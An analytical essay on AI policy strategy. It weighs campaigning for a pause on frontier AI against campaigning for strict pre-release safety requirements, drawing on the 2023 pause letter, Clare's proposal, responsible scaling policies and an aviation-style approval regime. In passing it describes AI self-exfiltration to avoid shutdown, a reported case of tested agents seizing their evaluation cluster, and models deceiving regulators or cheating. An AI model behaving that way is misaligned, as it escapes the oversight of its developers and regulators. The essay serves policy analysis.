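# Should AI safety advocates campaign for strict pre-release safety requirements instead of a pause?

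## The two demands and where the proposal came from

AI safety advocates want to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, whether because someone misuses it or because its developers lose control of it. They disagree about what to ask governments for. Some campaign for a pause, meaning a halt to the development of AI models beyond a set level. In October 2023 the researcher Stephen Clare argued that governments should instead make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Clare thought this demand would be easier to win and was closer to what most people worried about AI want.

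Both demands concern frontier models. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, translate and answer medical questions, whereas older systems did a single job. Because the technology keeps improving, a model at the frontier one year is usually behind it the next.

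A developer makes such a model by training it on specialised chips, which process an enormous quantity of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The developer may later release the model by letting outsiders use it through a chat product or a programming interface, or by publishing its files for anyone to download. Before release, the company's own staff often use the model for their work, which is called internal deployment, and a company may keep a model in-house permanently. A pause applies to development, and so chiefly to training, whereas a pre-release requirement, taken literally, applies only to release. By then the model already exists, and people inside the company may already rely on it.

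### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organisations calling for more AI regulation. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

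The demand for a pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the Future of Life Institute did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that very few developers could train models of the size in question. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. It also conceded that the wider reforms it hoped for would take longer than six months.

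The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted governments to create new regulators for AI, a system of auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. Much of what Clare later offered as an alternative to a pause was already in the most famous call for a pause, under a different headline.

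Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading scientists in the field, signed the letter, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the scholar Gillian Hadfield as fellow signatories. By the end of March, the Future of Life Institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and by August 2026 the counter on the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures. The early numbers call for some caution because the institute admitted that some people had maliciously added false names before it tightened its checks, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text.

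No laboratory paused its work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause, as Mollman reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023). Six months later, the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Aguirre (2024), the institute director who had organised the letter, wrote in the anniversary piece *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to let people say in public that they wanted to slow down without looking like Luddites.

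By that autumn the Future of Life Institute was already talking less about a halt and more about rules. When the six months ended, it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Aguirre told Axios he hoped the coming British summit on AI safety would help with "slowing down" development, which the reporter took as a subtle change from the original goal.

### Kinds of pause

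People who argue about "a pause" often have different policies in mind. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The 2023 letter is the usual example, although it asked for "at least" six months, which doesn't set an exact end date. In *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reviews a September 2023 online debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. He reports that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for a plain six-month halt. He thought this was because the letter had been a compromise between more definite positions, and people had signed it to support one or another of those.

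A conditional pause ends when developers, or society more widely, have met a stated condition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far outperforms people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute reports about 134,000 signatories. A condition can also determine when a pause begins. In that case, development continues until tests reveal some dangerous capability, then stops until the developer shows that it has the risk under control.

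Some laboratories had made voluntary commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the institute's safety index found those commitments weakened or gone at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute campaigns on this subject, so its index is not neutral.

An indefinite pause has neither an end date nor a condition for ending it. The closest option in Alexander's survey is a "total stop", for people who expect advanced systems to deceive any regulator or to be dangerous even during testing. He could imagine it gaining a few decades. An indefinite halt might also happen without anyone choosing it. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, saw a considerable chance that society would impose an "indefinite de facto ban" on AI development. A de facto moratorium is a halt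 that results from requirements nobody meets or approvals nobody grants, without any formal prohibition. The idea is important here because strict safety requirements are an obvious way to cause such a halt.

### Kinds of pre-release requirement

"Prove it is safe first" covers rules of very different strength. At the weak end, the law requires developers to disclose their tests. For example, Aguirre describes President Biden's 2023 executive order as directing developers to share their safety test results with the government. This gives officials information, but doesn't by itself give anyone the power to block a model's release.

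A stronger rule requires a model to pass an outside audit before release. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sketched one version in July 2023. A third-party auditor would try to make the model misbehave, for instance by copying itself to new servers to avoid being switched off or helping someone produce a biological weapon. If the auditor succeeded, the model would go back to the developer for more work. How much protection this gives depends on how good the auditors are and who chooses them.

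The strongest rule is an approval regime, which makes it illegal to sell or use a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Tegmark asked for this in September 2023, when he told Albergotti that the world needed an "FDA for AI", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. China already had an approval process for chatbots, and Aguirre cited it to Axios as proof that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to.

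An approval regime differs from ordinary regulation mostly in the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence. This matters most when the evidence is weak. The manufacturer of a new cough medicine, for example, must convince the regulator that the medicine is safe enough before any pharmacy may stock it, so if the trials are inconclusive, it stays off the shelf. If the burden lay with the state instead, pharmacies could sell the medicine from the first day unless the regulator showed that it was harming people, and the same inconclusive trials would leave it on sale.

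The strictest versions of the two demands begin to overlap. A law that forbids training any larger model until the developer has shown that it will be safe could be called an approval regime or a conditional pause, and it is hard to say what difference the name would make. Tegmark has combined the two demands himself. In remarks that The Decoder reported, he said that more powerful models must wait until they can meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards "will naturally cause the pause". Alexander's essay describes a similar idea, a "regulatory pause", in which governments halt frontier development only until they have set up an agency to vet it.

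### Clare's proposal

Clare (2023) argued for changing the demand in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, posted on the EA Forum on 23 October 2023. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. According to his profile from about that time, Clare worked on international institutions for managing advanced AI at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He later became one of the two lead writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

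The post is short, and its model is British opposition to housebuilding, whose organisers seldom say they are against houses and ask instead for conditions that builders struggle to meet. Clare suggested that governments set up the equivalent of a planning system for new AI models, in which companies would have to prove to officials that their models are safe. He listed what advocates might ask for:

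- independent safety audits
- ethics reviews
- economic analyses
- environmental assessments
- public reports on risks and on the measures taken against them
- compensation for people whose livelihoods automation disrupts

He left the list open for other measures that might plausibly limit the risks. Of the measures he named, the public reports are a disclosure requirement, the audits could be anything from advisory to decisive, and compensation is not a safety test. Only the planning system, in which an official can refuse permission, makes the whole an approval regime. An advocate could therefore win most of the items on the list and still have no way to stop a dangerous release.

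Clare claimed two advantages for the approach. First, a demand that companies ensure their systems are safe is politically harder to argue against than a demand that they stop. Second, it reflects what people worried about AI want, which is safe progress, more accurately than a campaign to halt development does. Clare did not know anybody who thought AI had no upside, and many of the people most afraid of it were also excited about what it might do for medicine and human flourishing.

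In the original post, Clare imagined a reader objecting that the requirements look very hard to meet, since new models gain capabilities suddenly and nobody can predict how they will affect society. He replied, "Well, exactly." If the demands stopped AI systems from being built "for a while", he wrote, that would be because developers had found no way to build them without hurting people. He edited the post the next day in response to feedback, removing that passage and the environmental assessments and adding a statement that the proposal is not about pausing AI. The edited version still accepts that the requirements might be hard to meet in practice. The post can therefore be read as proposing either a route to something like a pause that more people would accept, or a different policy with a different aim.

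The proposal is also ambiguous about when companies would have to prove safety, which matters at least as much. Clare wanted them to prove their systems safe "before they release them into the world, or even train them at all". A requirement that applied only before release would not restrict training or internal deployment, while one that applied before training would cover development from the start. Most of the post concerns release, and Clare does not say how a company could prove anything about a model it has not yet trained.

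In a note on the post, Clare credited Peter McIntyre with pointing out that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had already made a version of the argument. Klein made it in Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours, which came out on 24 July 2023 according to Podchaser's listing for *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023). Klein did not think "We're going to slow you down" was a winning political position, but he thought "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" was a sensible way to slow things down.

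His example of X was interpretability, the ability to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. Klein thought advocates could win a political fight for an interpretability standard that no major system then on the market would meet, and he allowed that the standard might be impossible to reach. He also wanted more attention to liability, which makes a company pay after the harm instead of requiring proof beforehand. He was more doubtful about audits than Clare was. After talking to some auditors, he was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them properly, and he worried that a weak audit would only make a model look safe.

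The argument continued in 2026, when Leicht attacked a new round of US pause proposals in the essay *Press Play To Continue*. Its subtitle, "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics", agrees with the second half of Clare's title and contradicts the first.

### What evidence would bear on the choice

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a developer can show with current methods that a frontier model is safe. If no developer can, a strict approval regime would in effect be a moratorium, and the two demands would have much the same outcome. If developers can satisfy the regulator with paperwork that proves little, advocates might win the requirement easily but gain little from it.

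Clare's political claim can also be tested. Surveys can compare support for a pause with support for safety requirements, and the most useful ones would include a forced-choice question, so that people couldn't approve of both. Even a clear preference for requirements would not show that the pause campaign should stop, because a movement's more extreme groups can make its moderate groups look more reasonable or can discredit them by association. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect and have run experiments on it. Campaigns over earlier technologies offer rougher evidence about whether opposing a technology outright or demanding conditions on it did more to restrain it.

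Finally, the political record since 2023 shows which demands legislators took up, and whether the laws they passed gave anyone the power to stop a release or only the right to read the developer's test results.

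## The strategic argument and the objections to it

Clare's post is advice to campaigners, and the reasoning behind it comes down to three premises:

1. Governments are more likely to adopt a strict pre-release safety requirement than a pause.
2. The requirement is closer to what people worried about AI want, which is safe progress.
3. If a developer can't show that its model is safe, the requirement stops the release anyway, so campaigners lose little by not asking for a pause.

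If all three premises are true, campaigners who switch to the requirement get nearly as much protection as a pause would give, with a better chance of success. But the premises must all be true of the same policy. A requirement mild enough for governments to adopt readily may not stop any release, and one strict enough to do so may be as hard to win as a pause.

### Whether a requirement is easier to win

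Clare's argument is mostly about how the demand for safety requirements sounds. Few politicians want to defend a company's right to sell something it can't show to be safe, whereas opponents of a pause can talk about lost cures and lost growth. An October 2026 article in Observer gives this some support. It argues that chip makers, data centres and AI laboratories should carry on as they were, so it would be no use to a pause campaign. But it also calls for thorough testing of new frontier models before general release, as happens with drugs, and argues that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own model.

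But the article supports only a mild requirement. The author was open to letting the industry run the tests under agreed standards and wanted a process that would not unnecessarily constrain research. The author therefore seems unlikely to back a rule that kept every new model off the market for years.

A developer that expects its models to fail a strict safety requirement would lose about as much from it as from a pause, so it has about as much reason to lobby against the requirement. Developers fought California's SB 1047, which would have required far less than state approval. A strict requirement would still give advocates an advantage, though perhaps not a large one, because developers would have to explain in public why they should release a model without showing that it is safe.

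Holly Elmore, now the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued a month before Clare that a pause is the better message. A public campaign needs a demand that is short and hard to misread. "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things, she thought, and every added complication gives someone a chance to corrupt the policy. "Prove it's safe first" is also short, but it doesn't specify who judges the proof or at what stage. "Pause" is also unclear, and Astral Codex Ten reported that the participants in the 2023 online debate couldn't agree on what it meant.

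Leicht gives a more specific reason to think a pause is hard to win, at least in the United States. He was responding to a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres, which house the chips developers use to train and run models. The proposal's sympathisers came from the populist wings of both parties, and he doubted that such a coalition could gather 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates might even find condemning the pause the easiest way to show they weren't against technology.

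This helps Clare less than it first appears to. Leicht's programme starts with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, and then builds up a market of independent assessors. Legislators would write narrow rules only after that, to fix the problems the assessors had found. He doesn't propose that officials should approve each model. Even if he is right that a pause is unpopular in Congress, that is no reason to think Congress would pass a strict approval regime. Public opinion can't settle the point by itself either, since US polls have found majorities for both policies.

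### How far apart the two sides are

Clare's claim that a requirement is closer to what advocates want assumes that pause campaigns want something different, but their own descriptions suggest otherwise. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira introduced Elmore by describing PauseAI US as working for an international treaty to pause frontier development "until it's safe to proceed". That is a conditional pause, with the same condition Clare wanted companies to meet.

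Elmore said much the same in the EA Forum's September 2023 debate. She wanted a global, indefinite halt to frontier development until it was safe to continue, and described her broad goal as moving the burden of proof onto AI companies. She even liked the mechanism that Clare would soon recommend. She cited an estimate that US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to assess a project's environmental effects, and thought a similar delay would be a godsend if dangerous AI might be only five years away.

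David Manheim, another participant, came closest to combining the two demands. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he suggested an agency that would quickly approve small models and routine new uses but examine frontier models for signs of danger, such as the ability to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. The pause he had in mind was in effect a ban by default, under which developing a frontier model would be illegal until the regulator had reviewed evidence of its safety. He told a critic who preferred something like a drug regulator that the gap between their positions was "primarily semantic".

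As the critic pointed out, a call for a pause looks like a demand that the industry prove AI can be safe in general, whereas a drug regulator asks each company for evidence about its own product. This difference affects how the restriction ends. A company with good evidence can apply by itself under an approval regime, but under a general halt it may have to wait until governments agree to lift the halt for everyone. Manheim's version lets companies apply individually, and so would any pause with a procedure for exceptions.

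Matthew Barnett objected that most people, unlike Manheim, take "moratorium" to mean that nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends, which is roughly what the 2023 open letter had asked for. He also expected governments to extend a temporary halt by default, because he saw no way for a company to "prove" a new AI system safe. He took this as an argument against a pause, although he was willing to consider licensing. But a licensing authority that demanded proof would have the same problem, so his argument counts equally against the strict version of Clare's proposal.

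The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause because she thought it would increase the danger. She argued that the pause governments would probably enact would leave out some countries and exempt chip development, so chips would keep improving. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as she assumed, it would grow 16-fold in a decade. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this accumulated computing power, known as a compute overhang, at once, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could respond. She also worried that safety researchers would have only older models to experiment on during the pause.

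Both of these problems come from stopping training. If a requirement applied only to release, training could continue and researchers could study the newest models, so someone who shares Belrose's worries has a reason to prefer it to a pause. But if developers had to meet a requirement before training and none could, the result would be the same overhang as a pause.

Manheim concluded afterwards that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and much less in their values. He thought most of those who were pessimistic about AI were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. This mostly supports Clare's description of what advocates want. But Manheim also found a group who wanted to return to pre-GPT-4 models for safety reasons, and Rob Bensinger defended something close to a total stop. For them, asking companies to prove safety instead would be a real concession.

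The phrase "safe progress" also faces an objection from the other direction. Some advocates say they favour technology in general and make one exception for AI. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth, until halting AI is like halting technology itself. A safety requirement avoids this problem only if some models pass. If none do, its supporters are holding back the same growth as pause campaigners, and would also have to argue that the danger is great enough to justify doing so.

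### When nobody can show that a model is safe

Clare reassures pause supporters that a strict requirement would stop unsafe models even without a pause. Critics reply that such a requirement would either amount to a pause or be much weaker than one.

A safety requirement is much weaker if it applies only to release. The Observer article compares AI laboratories with pharmaceutical ones, where chemists can work on dangerous compounds because nothing reaches patients without testing. But an AI system, unlike a compound, might try to get out of the laboratory. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discuss a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. A rule about release would not have covered that test. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency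 until 2026, thinks the incident unfolded almost exactly as an attempted AI takeover would.

Supporters of a release requirement can make two replies. The first is that a company that can't sell access to its new models loses revenue it needs to train the next ones, which would slow development somewhat without any rule about training. The effect would be weaker for a company with patient investors, or one that expected to profit from using its best models internally. The second and more direct reply is to apply the requirement before training, as Clare's post allows. Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) suggests that governments might require extra protective measures before developers train models larger than those that already exist. Some of those measures could take a long time, and Christiano expected that such policies would often lead to temporary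 pauses in practice.

At that point the requirement is a conditional pause, and opponents can say so. Whether this matters depends on how much of the political advantage comes from not calling it a pause. Clare's comparison with housing suggests that much of it might, because campaigners got strict limits on building without asking for a ban. But AI companies have more money and better lawyers than most builders, and they would probably tell legislators that the rule works as a pause.

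Even a strict regulator would not satisfy people who want a total stop. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that regulation might still do better than a stop, because heavy regulation tends to last and the regulator might occasionally approve something safe. But an approval regime depends on the quality of its tests, and if advanced systems can deceive regulators, passing those tests would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

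Safety requirements might also give false reassurance. If Congress passed a law requiring safety audits, many people would conclude that the government had dealt with the problem. Support for anything stronger might fall, more money might flow into an industry that now looked respectable, and the companies could use that money to weaken the rules. A commenter under Clare's post described roughly this sequence. A pause could mislead people too, because they might think the danger had passed if it ended on schedule with nothing solved. But the risk seems larger with safety requirements, because people can see when a pause is over, whereas an approval process can go on for years without outsiders learning how little its tests measure. The risk seems larger still if the companies choose their own auditors.

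Clare's deleted remark "Well, exactly", about requirements that looked too hard to meet, also raises a problem of honesty. An advocate who privately wants a halt, and who asks for proof of safety because no company can supply it, misleads the legislators who vote for the rule. If this reasoning becomes public, as Clare's did on a public forum, companies can also quote it to argue that the safety tests are a pretext.

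However, an advocate can honestly demand something difficult. They can believe that no company will show its next model to be safe and still sincerely want the model released if one does. The demand is honest if the advocate would accept the release of a model that met the requirements, and the best way to make that credible is to state in advance what evidence would be enough. Even Clare's edited post doesn't specify what a company would have to show.

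### Stigma and careless firms

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who supports a pause, replied to Clare that policy wasn't the campaign's main purpose. He thought regulation was weak, slow and often ineffective. He thought calling for a pause helped by making the public aware of the risk of extinction and by attaching a moral stigma to the AI industry, which would make it harder for the industry to raise money, recruit talented people and keep public support. He acknowledged that many of the campaign's organisers might disagree with him.

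A pre-release requirement would give up much of this. Although it implies that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, a company that passes gets official certification that its product is acceptable. Few people think it shameful to work for a manufacturer of approved medicines. Elmore's remarks in 2026 are an example of Miller's alternative in practice. She told Shapira that nobody could be serious about safety and work at Anthropic, and that she had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company.

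The case against stigmatizing work at AI companies is that advocates may need the people it drives away. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes Alexander's version of this argument and rejects it. Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. In that case, he argues, a good outcome depends on having companies and employees who care about preventing AI from escaping human control, and telling all such people to quit would leave the work to others. Zvi replies that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason, and that those who resign and raise the alarm obviously do have an effect. Both arguments are about how to treat AI company employees, not whether to demand a pause. A campaigner could ask for a treaty without attacking employees, or for an approval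 regime while attacking them, although demanding a pause makes it harder to stay on friendly terms with a company that refuses to pause.

Another commenter under Clare's post thought that bureaucratic hurdles would slow only the most responsible companies, and that dangerous systems would then come from firms that ignored the law or countries that had not passed one. Somebody replied that the same was true of a pause, which is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. Belrose had already argued this about a pause in more detail, predicting that illegal labs would appear and that the least careful researchers would move to countries without restrictions.

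The objection is strongest against voluntary promises, which only careful firms make. A law binds every company in the government's jurisdiction, and a rule about release can reach further than a rule about training, because a foreign company that wants American customers must also comply. A release rule can't reach a model that people use only abroad, and it would be hard to enforce on model files that anyone can download. Either policy would need international agreement to cover those cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complained that debates about a pause had mostly got stuck because critics kept falsely claiming that it had to be unilateral, though he accepted that there were good objections. A fair comparison treats both policies as treaties or both as national laws, but critics on each side sometimes compare a treaty for their own policy with a national law for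 the other.

### Responsible scaling policies as conditional pauses

In the autumn of 2023, some researchers thought they could avoid choosing between a pause and safety requirements. The research organisation METR had been helping companies write responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more powerful until those measures improve.

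In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that pause campaigners ought to want responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Hubinger praised the campaigners for building public support but complained that they had no coherent policy, which RSPs supplied. Under this approach, which Hubinger called "evaluation-gated scaling", a company tests its model for specified dangers at set points in development. If the company finds a danger it isn't ready for, it stops until it has the necessary protections, and then continues. The tests can stop training as well as release, so the approach avoids the main weakness of a rule about release alone.

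Critics in the comments wanted the companies to name the tests and the scores that would trigger a halt. They worried that without these details policymakers would get a misleadingly good impression. Hubinger conceded a larger problem, which was that the plan depended on evaluations nobody had yet invented, ones that reveal whether researchers understand a model. If nobody ever built them, he wrote in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, his account of how things could go well would not work. He didn't consider this a flaw, because any account of success had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. But a pause campaigner could use the same premise to argue for stopping until the evaluations exist.

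The policies also lacked any means of enforcement. METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and presented the policies as a first step. Anthropic bore this out in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

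Anthropic's decision shows that a company is unlikely to sustain a conditional pause alone, because it loses ground to competitors that made no such promise. This is a reason to put the condition in law, and it doesn't show that a conditional pause can't work. Governments would face some of the same pressure. If a foreign company were about to overtake the domestic ones, legislators would hear the argument that persuaded Anthropic, and they could change the law, though that is harder than changing a company policy.

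Christiano's position has moved towards stopping earlier. In the lectures he and Wiblin published in 2026, he says that no available method can yet be relied on to prevent models from cheating and deceiving people. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later when it matters. This reverses the usual order of a conditional pause, in which development continues until a test reveals danger.

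### Stopping too much and stopping too little

How strict a demand should be depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Leicht thinks a badly designed pause could be worse than none, even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. He argues that democracies currently control most of the supply chain for advanced AI, several private companies compete at the frontier, and progress depends on huge data centres that governments can monitor. If the United States stopped alone, he thinks, money, chips and researchers would eventually move to countries whose governments democratic voters couldn't influence. He thinks only an enforceable treaty would prevent this, but he expects politicians to settle for a quick domestic pause and leave the treaty for later.

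*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, interprets Leicht as treating a pause like a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible histories, which he opposes because he thinks the present one is better than average. On this reading, the argument depends heavily on how long the pause lasts, since most of the same companies and chip factories would still be there after a year but might not be after twenty.

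A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* questioned Leicht's prediction that a bill written by a broad anti-AI coalition would leave out the parts that matter for catastrophic risk. The commenter pointed out that Sanders's proposal already included a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws. This is fair evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't answer the underlying worry, because Leicht had discussed the ban and thought that supply chains would eventually move around it. He also predicted that safety advocates might get "deployment frictions" in bargaining but no limits on internal development. That would be a bad result for a pause campaign, and it is roughly what a weak pre-release requirement would achieve.

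In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She expects that badly designed rules will usually just slow development by accident, which she counts as the same small harm. She also sees little risk that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since they are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

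Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress would be hard to restart after a pause. In the short run, progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which depends on market sentiment. A pause would scare investors away, leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. This could plausibly delay AI by some years, but it is a less convincing reason to expect that nobody would ever build advanced AI, because better chips make each later attempt cheaper. A stronger reply to Grace is Leicht's argument that some bad rules mostly move AI development elsewhere rather than slow it.

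Neither Grace nor wolajacy gives a clear reason to prefer either strict pre-release requirements or a pause. If a strict requirement turns into a de facto moratorium, someone who agrees with Grace need not mind, but someone who agrees with wolajacy should fear it as much as a pause, since investors are unlikely to care which law keeps a company from selling its products.

### A break-even calculation

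A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements could change the choice between campaigns. If two campaigns cost the same, the value of each is how much it raises the chance that its policy is adopted, multiplied by how much that policy would reduce the risk.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%. A pause would lower it by 10 percentage points, to 10%, and a pre-release requirement would lower it by 4, to 16%. A pause campaign has a 4% chance of success and a requirement campaign has a 20% chance. The pause campaign would then reduce the risk by an expected 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points, and the requirement campaign would reduce it by 0.20 × 4 = 0.8. On these numbers, campaigners should ask for the requirement.

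More generally, write *p* for a campaign's chance of success and *r* for the risk its policy removes. The requirement campaign is worth more when

*p*(requirement) × *r*(requirement) > *p*(pause) × *r*(pause).

Dividing both sides by *p*(pause) × *r*(requirement) gives

*p*(requirement) ÷ *p*(pause) > *r*(pause) ÷ *r*(requirement).

In this example, a pause removes 2.5 times as much risk as the requirement, so the requirement is the better goal only if it is more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Here it is five times as likely. If the requirement also covered training and nobody could meet it, it might remove as much risk as a pause. It would then be the better goal even if it were only slightly more likely to succeed, which is the situation Clare's argument depends on.

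Bargaining can reverse the result. Suppose legislators exempt internal deployment and let companies choose their auditors, so that the requirement removes only 1 point of risk. The break-even ratio rises to 10, and the campaign is worth 0.2 points, half as much as the pause campaign. The concessions would probably make the law easier to pass, but its chance of passing would have to double to 40% for the campaign to match the pause campaign. Bargaining can also weaken a pause. If half of all enacted pauses were the unilateral kind Leicht fears, and those added 6 points of risk, an enacted pause would remove only 2 points on average, and the campaign for it would be worth 0.08 points.

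One campaign may also change the other's chances. Suppose the pause campaign makes the requirement look moderate, and so raises other groups' chance of winning it by 12 percentage points. That adds 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 to the pause campaign's value, for a total of 0.88, slightly more than the requirement campaign is worth. If the pause campaign instead discredits everyone who worries about AI and lowers that chance by 12 points, its value falls to -0.08, and it does more harm than good. A gain of 10 points would make the two campaigns equal in value, and a loss of 10 points would reduce the pause campaign's value to zero.

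| Invented scenario | Requirement campaign (points of risk removed) | Pause campaign (points of risk removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bargaining weakens the requirement to 1 point | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Half of enacted pauses add 6 points of risk | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Pause campaign raises the requirement's chance by 12 points | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Pause campaign lowers the requirement's chance by 12 points | 0.8 | -0.08 |

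## What proving safety would involve and whether developers can do it

Clare's post left open what companies would have to show. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives one detailed answer, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. An agency like the FAA would have power over AI, and a model's life would be divided into phases. At the end of each phase, the company would need the agency's approval to go further.

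### One model's path through an approval regime

Suppose a company plans a successor to its best model. It first tells the agency how much computation the training will take. The scheme covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold Salvador took from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model had reached that level at the time, and few companies could afford to, so the agency would have few applications to review. It could also choose to review a smaller model with an unusual design.

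The new model is above the threshold, so the company must apply for permission to train it. The application describes the model's design and training data, the schedule, and the safety measures. It also covers the security of the data centre, because anyone who stole a copy of the model could ignore every later rule. The company must also predict, within a margin of error, how capable the model will be at various points during training. A board of officials and independent experts examines these predictions closely because they determine how much protection the company needs.

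Once training starts, the company tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is turning out much more capable than expected, the company must strengthen its security. In an extreme case the board can order the company to stop training, so the approval regime includes a conditional pause. Salvador's example of such a case is a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve much further.

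While the model trains, the agency and the company agree on a list of requirements for the finished model and on experiments to test each one. The company then runs the experiments. The agency, which has full access to the model's internal workings, repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, ask for approval for a narrower use, or change the model and repeat many of the tests. The agency's certificate sets out where and how the company may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Afterwards, the company has to keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

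There is no separate checkpoint before internal deployment. A company could apply for a certificate that covers only use by its own trusted employees, and might then face lighter requirements on matters such as bias. But Salvador lists covert internal use among the main enforcement problems. Once the company has the finished model on its own computers, outsiders would find it hard to tell an authorised experiment from an engineer using the model for ordinary work.

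*Certified Safe* also says that the first version of the regime might check models only before release, and add a check before training later, when models become more tempting to steal. Clare's proposal had the same ambiguity. A legislature seeking a compromise could drop the check before training and still say it had created an approval regime.

### Writing the requirements

The FAA can tell a manufacturer exactly what to prove. For example, from 400 feet above the runway, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, which engineers can measure. New designs need extra rules (the Airbus A380 needed 32), but most of the requirements already exist when the manufacturer applies.

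Salvador wants the requirements for AI to be just as specific and measurable, and comprehensive enough that a model meeting all of them would be safe to deploy. But *Certified Safe* doesn't include a full list of them. It suggests a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of bias, which is easy to measure, but no equivalent threshold for the danger that a model will escape its developer's control. It also warns that very specific requirements can leave out something important while giving an illusion of safety. The design therefore specifies who decides and when, but mostly leaves open what counts as proof.

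Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles and moving towards detailed rules as regulators learn. They reason that many safety practices are still new and that regulators have limited expertise. This approach seems sensible, but it makes the law's effect hard to predict. If the law says only that frontier systems should be "safe and secure", officials could approve almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how strict they are. Advocates who won such a law would still have to fight over its interpretation.

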